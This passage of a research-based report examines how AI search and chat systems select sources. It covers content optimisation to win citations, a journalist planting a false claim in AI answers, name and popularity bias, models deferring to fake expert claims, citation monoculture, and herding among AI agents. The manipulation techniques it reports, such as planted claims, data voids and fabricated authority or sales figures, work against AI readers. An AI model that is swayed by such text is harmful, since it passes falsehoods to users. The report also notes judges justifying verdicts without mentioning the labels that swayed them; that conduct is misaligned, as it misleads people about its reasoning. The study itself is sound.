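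Later tests were less encouraging. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of the field, describes a benchmark by Puerto and colleagues with about 1,900 queries and 16,360 documents. Only three of the 54 combinations of rewriting method and subject area, across six subject areas, gave a clear improvement. All three involved recommending products rather than answering questions. Some methods lowered a page's rank.

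Gains also shrank as more pages adopted the same method. Suppose an answer has room for one citation and ten equally good pages compete for it, so each has a 10 percent chance. If rewriting makes one page twice as likely to be cited as each of the others, its chance rises to 2/11, or about 18 percent. Once all ten use the method, each is back at 10 percent.

Most of these tests gave the model a fixed set of texts, but Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, published their pages on a real website. They invented 80 brands in unusual product categories and gave each brand six products with identical specifications and almost identical prices. One product had a plain description and reviews, and the other five had versions each rewritten by a different method. The researchers then gave the links to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini and Grok and asked for a ranking.

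The most effective method by a wide margin, CORE, repeatedly revises a text based on how AI models rank each version. The product it promoted came first for 76 percent of the brands on ChatGPT, 68 percent on Grok and 66 percent on Gemini, compared with 17 percent by chance. The facts about the products were the same, so the wording made the difference.

But CORE's success partly depended on the order of the links. On ChatGPT, it came first 74 percent of the time with the links in one order and 94 percent with the order reversed. Any two of the three systems agreed on the best product for only about half to two-thirds of the brands. When Kong and colleagues gave the same texts directly to a Claude model without web access, it ranked the CORE version last on average and chose the plain one most often. CORE had also learned partly from ChatGPT's rankings of earlier versions, so its result there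 may not carry over to systems it hasn't learned from.

The biggest limitation is that the systems received the links instead of having to find them. Rewriting a real page can't help unless a search returns it first, and in Chen and Koudas's data, most of the selection happens at that step.

Kong and colleagues also checked whether the rewritten descriptions stayed true to the specifications. An automated check flagged 86 of the 400 for numbers that the specifications didn't support, including all 80 from the method that adds statistics. Adding statistics was one of the most successful techniques in the 2023 paper, and a source with real measurements can use it honestly. A source without any would have to make the statistics up, which a language model can do as easily as it adds other kinds of polish.

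The best-supported way to get more citations is to answer the questions people ask, in words close to theirs. This would help a salesman with no data as much as the engineer with data from 200 houses, because a page can match a question perfectly and still answer it wrongly.

### Planting a claim

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that one article on a personal website can put a false claim into AI answers. He published a ranking of the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs on his own site, put himself first, and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. The site doesn't get much traffic, he told Scientific American in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, but within 24 hours Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim to anyone who asked. Claude did not repeat it, he reported in *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026).

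Germain's test was about as easy as it could be. Nobody else had written about hot-dog-eating tech journalists, so a search for them could hardly return anything but his page. The systems had no popularity signals to use, no competing account and no reason in their training data to doubt him. A false claim about heat pump savings would have to compete with thousands of other pages for a handful of citations. Germain showed that planting a claim can work, but we can't infer how often it works from a few tests on subjects he chose.

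The audits give some idea of what happens on busier subjects. In Yang's data, between 90 and 96 percent of citations to news outlets with a quality rating went to high-quality ones, depending on the company. But about a fifth of the news citations went to unrated outlets, which would include a site set up last month to spread a false story.

A "data void" is a subject on which little reliable material is available. Allaham and Diakopoulos mention the concern that AI systems fill such gaps with AI-generated pages. Data voids are also central to the dispute over the "Pravda" network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and that chatbots have sometimes cited. Some argue that the network publishes so much in order to get its claims into AI systems, and that this is working. Others argue that, whatever its owners intend, chatbots cite it mainly on obscure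 questions that hardly anyone else has written about.

Counting how often chatbots cite the network can't settle this, because both explanations predict some citations. A more useful test would compare questions that established outlets have covered heavily with questions they have barely covered. If the citations appear only in the second group, thin coverage explains most of them. Both explanations can be true, since someone who wants to plant a claim will do best where nobody has written about it. But they call for different remedies. Blocking the network's sites would stop its pages from appearing, but another site could fill the gap unless a reliable source writes about the subject or the AI system reports that it found very little.

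In May 2026 Google added a line to its spam policies to clarify that they cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026). The policies forbid techniques that deceive users or manipulate the search system into featuring a page. Gizmodo reports that they also forbid using AI to produce many pages that add nothing for readers, and that sites that break the policies can rank lower or disappear from the results.

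A rule like this works only if Google notices the violation. Germain publicly disclosed what he had done. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe a more ordinary case, in which companies publish AI-generated lists of the best products in their field and rank their own first. Such a list may be manipulation or an honest opinion, and a company that knows its list is dishonest has no reason to say so.

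## Do AI models judge a source by its content, its name or its popularity?

Counting citations can't show why an AI system picked a page. A well-known site may have better pages and more links from other sites, and may also appear in the model's training data. To separate these effects, researchers give a model the same text several times and change only one detail, such as the brand on the page or a claim about how many people liked it. If the model's choices shift consistently, that detail is the cause.

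### The same page under another name

Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, ran an audit and an experiment using products sold in Italy. For the audit, they wrote 80 questions about insurance, travel, sport, and fashion and beauty, such as which motorbike insurance to choose. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar answered each question many times, with web search on and off, for a total of 19,200 answers. The researchers measured the popularity of 1,176 brands by how often people in Italy googled their names.

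The most popular fifth of the brands appeared 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand, depending on the system and on whether the researchers counted mentions or links to the brand's own site. Web search did not reduce this advantage. A brand that people googled ten times as often as another was mentioned in 0.87 more answers per 100 with search off and 0.89 more with search on.

One reason may be that GPT-5.5 is more likely to include popular brands in its first search query, which it writes before seeing any results. In the travel answers, that query contained 45 percent of the mentioned brands from the most popular fifth, but only 7 percent of those from the least popular fifth. Search results probably favour popular brands as well, since people write more about them. Of the brands GPT-5.5 mentioned, 95 percent also appeared on a page its search had returned.

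The advantage of better-known brands shrank slightly when the question included three sentences about the buyer's circumstances, experience and budget. The gap between a brand and one googled a tenth as often fell from 0.98 answers per 100 to between 0.80 and 0.89, depending on the buyer.

An audit can't rule out that popular brands are better. In the experiment, Monaco and his co-authors took 24 of the questions and, for each, gave four models (the same three and DeepSeek V3.2) five real product pages to rank for a shopper. They changed only the brand and product names on one page, chosen because it usually ranked in the middle.

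| Change to the page | Places gained in a ranking of five |
|---|---|
| Real brand and product instead of invented ones | 0.44 |
| Real product name instead of an invented one, under the same real brand | 0.14 |
| Lesser-known real rival instead of an invented brand | 0.19 |
| Better-known real rival instead of a lesser-known one | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Same facts, rewritten to win citations | 0.02 (could be chance) |

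A gain of 0.44 places means that the page moved up in 44 of every 100 rankings, if it never moved by more than one place. The real name helped with all four models and all four kinds of product. Of the three rewrites, one put the key facts first, one made the text more fluent and one made it sound more authoritative. They helped far less than the best method in the optimisation tests described earlier.

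A better-known rival did no better than a lesser-known one. When both appeared with real products of their own, the better-known brand beat the invented one by 0.27 places and the lesser-known brand beat it by 0.29. In this experiment it mattered whether the models recognised a name, but not how famous it was. That seems to contradict the audit, but both results can be right if fame mainly affects which brands a system recalls and searches for, and has little effect once the system has the pages.

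Each of the lesser-known brands had come up in the models' own answers during the audit, so none was truly obscure. Web search was off during the experiment, so the models couldn't look for other evidence about an unfamiliar brand. Some caution about a name that nobody has mentioned is reasonable, but a model working from memory can't tell an invented company from an honest one founded last month.

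### News outlets and journals

An outlet's name also affects which news articles models cite. In *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025) collected 1,340 pairs of 2024 articles covering the same event, one from the left and one from the right according to AllSides, a site that rates political leaning. Five models answered a question about each event, citing the two articles, and all five cited the left-leaning one more often. GPT-4o's citations split about 55 to 45. In a sample of 50 pairs, human judges found the two articles equally relevant 94 percent of the time.

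The researchers then removed the outlets' names, and in another test swapped them between the two articles. They concluded that the tilt came from the names, not the text. The models were poor at recognising an article's leaning from its text, but almost always identified the leaning of a named outlet. Instructions to avoid political bias increased the tilt. The tilt doesn't show that the models favour left-wing politics, since they also associate an outlet's name with its general reputation.

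Reputation can be useful information, and AI models can take its relevance into account. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) put different names on equivalent news stories, research papers and products, and asked twelve mostly small models which was better. The models chose the paper labelled as coming from the New England Journal of Medicine 96 percent of the time when the papers were about medicine, but 19 percent of the time when they were about computer vision. This makes sense because a medical journal's name is better evidence about medicine than about computer vision. Likewise, the models chose the electronics shop Best Buy far more often for electronics than for groceries.

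The models used other credentials less sensibly. Some favoured outlets with more social media followers, and others favoured outlets with fewer. Stating an outlet's age had a different effect from stating the year it was founded, although both give the same information. The models were more consistent with a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, and always favoured the higher score.

The form of a name also affected choices. GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 percent of the time under its usual name but 53 percent under its handle on X. Khan and colleagues warn that a dishonest source might, conversely, gain by adopting a name that resembles a trusted one. When two models both had strong preferences among outlets, they usually ranked them similarly.

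### Experts, crowds and other AI models

A bare claim that "an expert" or "most people" chose something is a cleaner test of how models respond to authority and social proof than a familiar name is, because it carries far fewer associations from what the model has read.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, gave four models 5,000 multiple-choice questions in English and four Indian languages. They asked each question plainly, then again with a sentence about what somebody else had chosen. In every misleading version of a question, that sentence named the same wrong option. They counted how often a model that had first answered correctly switched to that option.

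The models switched 41.1 percent of the time when the sentence said that a subject expert had chosen the option, compared with 12.5 percent when it said that most people had. Other versions attributed the option to another AI assistant, or to a source that was correct a stated percentage of the time.

| Who chose the wrong option | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
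| A subject expert | 17.0% | 37.0% | 37.0% | 66.0% |
| Most people | 9.1% | 12.9% | 20.4% | 9.1% |
| Another AI assistant | 7.0% | 1.3% | 18.1% | 11.1% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 9.6% | 20.3% | 25.9% | 58.6% |
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 7.4% | 2.6% | 27.3% | 1.3% |

Following an expert is often sensible. The models got 49 percent of these questions right on their own. If a model is right half the time and a source is independently right 90 percent of the time, then in 100 questions there will be, on average, 45 where only the source is right and 5 where only the model is right. A model that disagrees with the source should therefore usually adopt the source's answer. If the source is right only 20 percent of the time, only the source will be right on 10 questions and only the model on 40, so the model should usually keep its own answer.

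By that standard, Gemma and Claude responded to the stated accuracy in the right direction. Qwen followed the bad source as often as the good one, which no interpretation justifies. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to anything, which protected it from false claims but would also make it slow to learn from a better source. A model should also be less willing to change its answer when it is more confident, but the experiment didn't measure confidence.

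The claims were false, and the models could not check them. Real claims may be false too, since anyone can write "experts agree" on a web page. The models also had to reply with a single letter, so they may defer less if they can reason first. Some of the switching may be noise, because Ravikiran and Vohra did not report how often the models switched to the same wrong option when nobody had recommended it.

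*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) also found that models follow experts more than friends or other AI models. It tested Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1 on yes-or-no questions in reading comprehension, reasoning and ethics. The prompt might say that nine domain experts had all answered no. When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the same wrong answer 37 percent of the time on reading comprehension, 39 percent on reasoning and 64 percent on ethics. When the nine were other language models, the figures were 16, 16 and 39 percent. Friends had about the same influence as language models.

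With no advice, the tested models got 10 to 12 percent of the reading questions wrong, and advice from nine mistaken AI models raised that by only a few points. When one expert and one AI model disagreed, the tested models changed their original answers in only 7 to 13 percent of cases, but 81 to 95 percent of those changes were to the expert's answer. When a friend took the expert's place, most of the changes were to the AI model's answer.

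### Popularity claims in recommendations

Popularity had a larger effect when models chose between products. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro to pick the best research paper, product or job candidate from a short list. In each list, one option was slightly better by a known standard. For example, the best product met all the shopper's requirements, while the others each missed one. The researchers then added a false claim to a weaker option.

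A claim of high sales cut the share of correct choices among products by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points, depending on the model. For papers, a claim of 12,000 stars on GitHub, a site where people share code, lowered the share by 8 to 25.5 points. Saying that a paper came from a famous institution, such as MIT, lowered it by between 10 points (GPT-4o) and 38 points (Gemini 3 Pro).

Some claims had little or no effect on the models. Boasting that a paper was an unprecedented breakthrough caused a drop of at most 3 points, and saying that a job candidate already had an offer from a famous company didn't help the candidate. The gap in quality mattered most. When the weaker job candidates lacked two of the three qualifications instead of one, GPT-4o picked the best candidate about 99 percent of the time with or without the false claims. So these cues may do little harm when one option is clearly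 best, and the most harm in close contests. The experiments on slim majorities described earlier found the same pattern in people.

When the researchers warned GPT-4o in the prompt to watch for such claims and focus on quality, the loss from the sales claim fell from 19.5 points to 8.5.

An answer can also have an advantage because it is well known, even if nobody mentions its popularity. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a question whose answer was Marie de' Medici, for which one model chose the more famous Marguerite of Valois. When they made the wrong options in multiple-choice questions more famous, judging by Wikipedia page views, the accuracy of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1-mini fell by about 6 to 7 points. Several smaller open models did as well as before or slightly better, perhaps because some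 famous names were easy to rule out, so the effect is less general than the title suggests.

Asking a model to explain its choice may not reveal these influences. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had two older models compare pairs of answers or stories labelled by author. GPT-4o picked the first answer 62 percent of the time when it was labelled as a human expert's and the second as an unknown author's. With the labels swapped, it picked the first answer 44 percent of the time. In every condition, the models justified their verdicts by citing qualities such as clarity and never mentioned the labels.

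### Knowing a record and using it

All these cues are rough substitutes for a track record. To see how models use a track record when they have one, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, gave 13 models invented cases in which two sources disagreed about a fact. One source had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers then swapped the two records and counted how many of each model's choices switched to the other source.

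With two possible answers, records like these make the odds about 7 to 1 in favour of the better source, so a model that used them fully would nearly always switch. The researchers also tested whether it mattered if several reports came from separate observations or from the same one.

| Model | Picked out the better record | Choices that changed when the records were swapped | Effect of separate observations |
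|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 1 point |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 27 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points | 55 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 70 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 0 points |

All six models could identify the source with the better record, but some ignored the record when they chose. GPT-5.4 and Claude responded more to whether the reports were independent, which is also a good reason to believe a claim. These results depend on the set-up, though. When the reports were arranged differently, independence shifted GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points.

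Changes to the prompt could get some models to use the track record. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question raised the effect of swapping the records from 1 point to 26. Organising those facts and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same changes had little effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. Each case stated the records plainly, which few web pages do.

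### Eleven models, one reading list

*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models choose fairly between papers based on content when they have no real author names or popularity claims to go on. The test used 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small AI model to imitate a larger one. The models saw each paper's real title and abstract, with invented author names, random years, and no journals or citation counts.

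Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each wrote 120 short reviews or position pieces. For each piece, the model saw 30 of the papers, drawn at random, and could cite at most ten. In trial runs without this limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30 papers and showed no clear preference.

A model that picked at random from the papers it saw would have given 15.6 percent of its citations to its twelve most-cited papers. The real models gave their top twelve between 23.3 and 30.2 percent. Each paper appeared about 30 times, so the chance that a random picker would never cite a given paper is about 3 in 100,000. Yet every model left at least two papers uncited, and one left 20 uncited.

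The models also agreed with one another. All eleven saw the same 30 papers for each piece. If each had picked a third of them independently, all eleven would have cited a given paper about six times in a million and passed it over about 1 percent of the time. In fact, all eleven cited 2.5 percent of the papers and passed over 19 percent. Models from different companies agreed nearly as much as models from the same company. The researchers call this "citation monoculture", meaning that many separate systems make the same choices because they share the same preferences.

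To find out where the shared preference came from, the researchers had the models reword every title and abstract. GPT-5 mini then chose almost exactly the same papers. When the researchers moved a paper's text to another entry in the list, the citations moved with it. So the preference depended on what a paper was about, not on its wording, polish or place in the list. Models favoured papers on core methods and theory, and neglected applied work such as a paper on detecting objects in 3D. The invented author names and dates accounted for about 5 percent of the variation in GPT-5 mini's preferences, mostly through the names.

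Eight human experts did 53 of the same tasks. The twelve papers they cited most got 18.9 percent of their citations, against 18.7 percent expected by chance in this smaller set. For the models, the figure on the same tasks was between 24.5 and 31.9 percent. The models concentrated their citations just as much when, like the experts, they only had to list papers, so having to write a review wasn't the reason.

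That doesn't quite show that experts have broader tastes, because one person did 41 of the 53 tasks, and a stable personal taste would have shown up there even if no other expert shared it. Perhaps this person thought most of the papers were about equally citable, or perhaps they didn't think picking ten from a list of made-up authors was worth much thought. The researchers estimate that the test could have missed a shared preference among the experts up to 7.5 percent as strong as the average model's. So the experts' choices are good evidence that the models' preference isn't obvious to every competent reader, but not that it is wrong.

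Using several models did little to reduce the overlap between reading lists. By chance, two lists in this experiment would share about 0.8 papers. Two lists by the same model shared about 0.5 more on average, and lists by an equal mixture of all eleven models shared about 0.36 more, so mixing removed only 28 percent of the excess. The best mixture the researchers found still left 55 percent of it on new tasks. That mixture used only the three models with the weakest preferences, and the best of those three on its own left 60 percent. Most of the gain came from avoiding the models with the strongest preferences, not from combining different views.

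### What happened over repeated rounds

AI systems will increasingly read papers that other AI systems wrote. To simulate this, the researchers ran the task for twelve rounds with eight of the models. After each round, the models' 120 new papers joined the pool, which grew from 120 to 1,440. Models still saw 30 randomly chosen papers.

By the last round, a typical list of 30 contained only two or three real papers. When a model was shown a real paper, it cited it 63 percent of the time on average, up from 33 percent in the first round. The model with the strongest preference for real papers cited 92 percent of those it was shown. Real papers now made up about 8 percent of the pool and got 15.6 percent of all citations, a much smaller share than before.

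This could happen even though the models never changed. If a model favours real papers, a real paper's strongest competitors are the other real papers on the list, and each round had fewer of them than the last. The researchers tested this by comparing lists within the same round, some of which happened to contain more real papers than others. For the model with the strongest effect, each additional real paper on the list lowered a real paper's chance of being cited by about 3 percentage points. This test can't rule out that the models favoured real papers because they were better than the AI-written ones.

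The models agreed less on which AI-written papers to cite. The correlation between how often one model cited a paper and how often another did was 0.68 for real papers and 0.20 for AI-written ones. Each model still cited some AI-written papers more often than others, but these were mostly different papers for each model.

The results cover a single research topic and a narrow range of tasks. The models chose from papers they were given and did not search for any. Being cited never made a paper more likely to appear again, so the growing preference for real papers was not the kind of feedback that drives cumulative advantage.

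### Different winners or the same winners

Monoculture and cumulative advantage both make success unequal, but monoculture produces more consistent winners. In the music market described earlier, each of the eight worlds had some very successful songs, but not always the same ones. The eleven models, by contrast, mostly favored the same papers.

Suppose four equally good pages compete in four separate worlds. In each world, one page gets 70 readers and the other three get 10 each. If early luck decides the winner, each page might win in one world, but if readers in every world share the same preference, the same page wins in all four.

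| | A different page wins in each world | The same page wins in all four |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient within each world | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Gini coefficient of the total readership | 0 | 0.45 |
| Average difference in a page's share between two worlds | 30 percentage points | 0 |

Someone who studied only one world couldn't tell which of the two processes was at work. Finding out takes several worlds, or several AI systems facing the same choice. Real cases are probably a mixture of both, since the best songs tended to do well in every world.

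These problems need different remedies because they have different causes. Cumulative advantage works by showing people what others chose, or by putting the leading options where more people see them. Hiding the counts, shuffling the order and collecting opinions before people see each other's will therefore weaken it. Alemohammad and his co-authors had already taken all these steps, including hiding the citation counts and giving every paper the same chance of appearing, and the models still picked the same papers.

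For the same reason, asking more models for a second opinion is a poor remedy for monoculture. If three chatbots recommend the same three pages about heat pumps, a reader may mistake something closer to one verdict for three independent ones. Adding choosers with different preferences would help more, and giving the models different criteria might too. The buyer descriptions and the rule for weighing evidence both changed what models chose, though neither experiment tested whether this makes separate models disagree more. Showing models the neglected papers more often might also help, but nobody has tested that here either.

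To reduce the influence of names, a system could rank pages with the names removed. This would eliminate the 0.44-place advantage of a real brand over an invented one, but the system could no longer use the fact that a medical journal is a better guide to medicine than to computer vision. One compromise would be to judge the content first without the name, then consider what is known about the source as separate evidence.

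A shared preference may not always be a fault. If the favoured papers really are the best, the same papers should win in every world. When luck produces different winners in different worlds, most of those worlds must have the order wrong. If the order is the same in every world, it may be right or wrong in all of them, and the agreement alone doesn't show which.

The models may even have inherited this preference from cumulative advantage among people. They may have learned from decades of human writing which kinds of paper people cite, including any that got an early lead through luck. If so, the models favour the same papers because they learned from the same history. Alemohammad and colleagues couldn't distinguish this from the possibility that the models agree about what makes a paper worth citing. Testing whether the favoured papers deserve the preference would require comparing them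 with the neglected ones on a measure that doesn't depend on the models' judgement, such as how well each paper's method works when other people try it.

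## Do AI agents copy one another, and do their choices feed back on what is popular?

The eleven models in the citation test never saw one another's choices, but many AI systems read rankings, reviews and pages that other AI systems produced. An AI agent is a language model that takes actions by itself, such as editing a page or recommending a product. If agents copy one another, an early lead in popularity could grow among them as it does among people.

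### The music market with AI agents

Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, rebuilt the music market described earlier, using AI agents in place of teenagers. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model could have learned in training which ones were popular. The agents saw titles and lyrics but heard no music, and each had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. Each agent looked at all 48 titles, picked four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation added one to the song's count.

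Each of 13 models had 17 separate worlds. In the independent world, 1,440 agents saw no counts. In eight worlds of 720 agents each, agents saw the counts next to the song titles, which were in random order. In the other eight, agents also saw the counts, but the list put the most recommended song first.

The researchers measured unpredictability as in the original experiment, by how much a song's share of all recommendations differed between two worlds. Showing counts increased unpredictability for every model. With sorted lists, the difference averaged 2.4 percentage points across the 13 models, compared with 0.3 between random halves of the independent world. A difference of 2.4 points is large, since the average share among 48 songs is 2.1 percent, and two worlds with no recommended song in common would differ by only 4.2 points.

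When the order was random, all 13 models were more unpredictable than people had been. With sorted lists, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less so. The eight models that answer without reasoning first were nearly twice as unpredictable as the five reasoning models.

Comparing inequality takes more care because the agents' choices were already unequal without any counts. Agents running on the same model tend to like the same titles.

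| | Gini coefficient without counts | Rise with counts, random order | Rise with counts, sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the original market | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.31 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Eight other models | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

Hashemi and colleagues also compared the choices of the first 30 agents in each world with those of the 690 who followed. Agents with the same tastes would choose similar songs even without copying, so the test is whether the first 30 agents' choices predict a song's popularity better than choices in the independent world do. The next table gives both correlations for the sorted lists, along with each model's score on a general index of AI ability.

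| Model | Ability index | Match with the independent world | Match between the first 30 and later agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 nano | 19 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 14 | 0.15 | 0.97 |
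| GPT-4o | 11 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 6 | 0.43 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| People | – | 0.56 | 0.72 |

In the worlds of Gemma 3 4B, the choices of the first 30 agents almost entirely determined the outcome, and the songs' appeal to agents choosing alone had very little influence. More capable models' choices differed less from the ones they made independently. The correlation between the ability index and the size of this difference was −0.85 with sorted lists and −0.55 with random order, though the second could be due to chance (p = 0.051). We can't tell whether ability or reasoning matters, because there were only 13 models and most of the capable ones were also reasoning models.

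The original market moved back towards the independent ranking over time, but the agents' markets did not do so reliably. With sorted lists, the change between the first and second half averaged close to zero.

The experiment can't show that agents are more prone to herding than people are, because their tasks differed. People heard the music, chose what to download and could sample as many songs as they liked, while agents read lyrics, made recommendations and could read only four songs. Following the counts is also fairly sensible for an agent picking four titles, since it knows almost nothing else about them. When the researchers let agents read 12 songs instead of four, their choices differed from the independent ones by about a third less, but the differences between models remained.

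It is also unclear why sorting the list made herding worse. People tend to pick from the top of a list, but most of the models hardly did so in the independent world. The researchers suggest listing the songs from least to most recommended, to test whether the models were responding to a song's position in the list or to its popularity ranking.

### When following becomes a trap

Some agents follow a majority so closely that a group can get stuck on an option its members wouldn't choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran groups of agents on nine models with 100 pairs of opposing opinions. One agent at a time saw what all the others thought and stated its own opinion. If m is the share of the group holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second, the chance that the agent picks the first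 is close to

P(m) = ½ {tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

Here h is the model's own leaning and β is how strongly it follows the majority. If the model leans slightly towards the first opinion (h = 0.1) but only 25 percent of the group hold it, then m = −0.5. With β = 0.5, the next agent picks that opinion with a probability of 40 percent, so its support recovers. With β = 2, the probability is 17 percent, so its support shrinks further.

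A group can get stuck in this way only if β is above 1 and the leaning is weak enough. Both conditions held for more than 60 percent of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent with Gemini and 30 percent with ChatGPT. On one question, the researchers added 35 agents that never changed their minds to a group of 50. The group switched sides and stayed there after the 35 had left. On the question of renewable energy or fossil fuels, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect.

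The share of a group needed to overturn a convention varies widely between AI models. According to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), it was 25 percent in experiments with human groups and ranged from 2 to 67 percent in AI groups, depending on the model.

### Copying on a live wiki

Outside the laboratory, researchers rarely know what an agent could see before it acted. One exception is a small public wiki that AI agents used in June 2026 to leave notes for one another while OpenAI was testing them on timed questions. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) analyses 5,929 edits made under 1,201 usernames. The agents had no memory of earlier runs and could find a page only by guessing its name or looking at a feed of the latest edits.

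When a page filled a fifth of the last 100 lines of the feed, the next agent chose it about a fifth of the time. The choice depended on how visible the page was at that moment. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, one with ten lines in the feed was about eight times as likely to be chosen as one with a single line. Pages with 50 past authors were chosen no more often than equally visible pages with a few.

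The researchers then simulated a population that follows only this rule. Each newcomer starts a new page 26 percent of the time, the rate they observed, and otherwise picks a random line from the last 100 in the feed.

| Share of pages that attracted at least | 5 usernames | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the wiki | 21% | 9.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| In the simulation | 19% | 8.4% | 2.8% | 0.5% |

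Writing on a page moves it back to the top of the feed, where the next agent is more likely to pick it. Copying recent choices can therefore concentrate attention on a few pages, even if nobody prefers popular ones.

The agents also seemed to copy one another's usernames. The names contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Scout" or "Helper", but only 256 of these were different. A simulation in which newcomers copy pieces of recent names, and invent 7 percent of them, produced 252 different pieces. This is weaker evidence than the page result, because the researchers chose the 7 percent partly to match the 256.

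For wording, they fitted a line. If a share ρ of the examples on a page use form A, the next agent uses A with probability

a + (1 − a − b)ρ

where a is the chance of using A when only B is on the page, and b is the reverse. An agent that saw only "#4" for the fourth question still wrote "R4" 5 percent of the time. If each generation read only what the previous one wrote, A's share would end up at a/(a + b), wherever it began. For terms that the agents had coined on the wiki, a and b added up to 0.09 on average, so the distance from that end point would take about seven generations to halve. For habits such as capital letters, the sum was 0.28 and it would take about two. An early lead would therefore fade, but slowly for new terms, which are also the easiest to plant.

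The study can't show that agents picked pages by copying, because it recorded what agents could see but not what they read. Agents with the same question arrived at about the same time, so many would have gone to the same page even without copying, and their edits would have filled the feed with that page. A simulation that reproduces the distribution doesn't rule this out, and neither do Price's formulas. Any copying may also have been useful, since it would have led agents to notes that could help them.

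Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, provides far more data but even less evidence of copying. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) studied 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. As on Reddit, a few posts got a huge number of comments and most got few. A post with ten times as many comments had only about six times as many upvotes, compared with about ten times as many on Reddit. An early study, *Let There Be Claws* (2026), found that upvotes were distributed more unequally than posts per account, with Gini coefficients of 0.992 and 0.601. But Moltbook has no parallel worlds to compare, so some of this inequality may reflect quality. About 17,000 people controlled its 1.5 million registered accounts, and nothing ensured that the agents acted on their own.

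### The loop as a recurrence

A much larger loop may run through the web, in which an AI system cites a source, and people and other AI systems see it, link to it and write about it. More mentions of the source would then appear in later search results and in the text used to train later models.

Let s be a source's share of the attention on a subject, and x = s/(1 − s) the odds that go with it. A simple model of the loop is

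xₜ₊₁ = r · xₜ^γ

where r is the odds the source would have if nobody could see what was popular, and γ is the strength of the feedback. If γ is 0, past attention makes no difference. If γ is 1, the odds are multiplied by r in every round, so a better source gains steadily.

Suppose two websites forecast heat pump savings, and site A's forecasts are worse. On merit, site A would get a third of the attention, so r = 0.5. But early luck gives it 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1.

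| Round | Weak feedback (γ = 0.5) | Strong feedback (γ = 2) | Strong feedback, smaller early lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 89% | 53% |
| 2 | 33% | 97% | 39% |
| 3 | 26% | 99.8% | 17% |

With weak feedback, site A loses its lead and its share eventually settles at 20 percent, less than it deserves, because the feedback now helps site B. With strong feedback, A's lead becomes permanent if it starts with an 80 percent share, but its share collapses if it starts with 60 percent. The threshold between these outcomes is at odds of r^(−1/(γ−1)), which here is 2, or a share of 67 percent.

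Lock-in requires γ above 1. In van de Rijt's reanalyses, people followed counts too weakly for lock-in. The wiki agents copied roughly in proportion to the counts, which corresponds to a γ of about 1. In the opinion experiments, β is the equivalent of γ when a group is evenly split, and it was often above 1.

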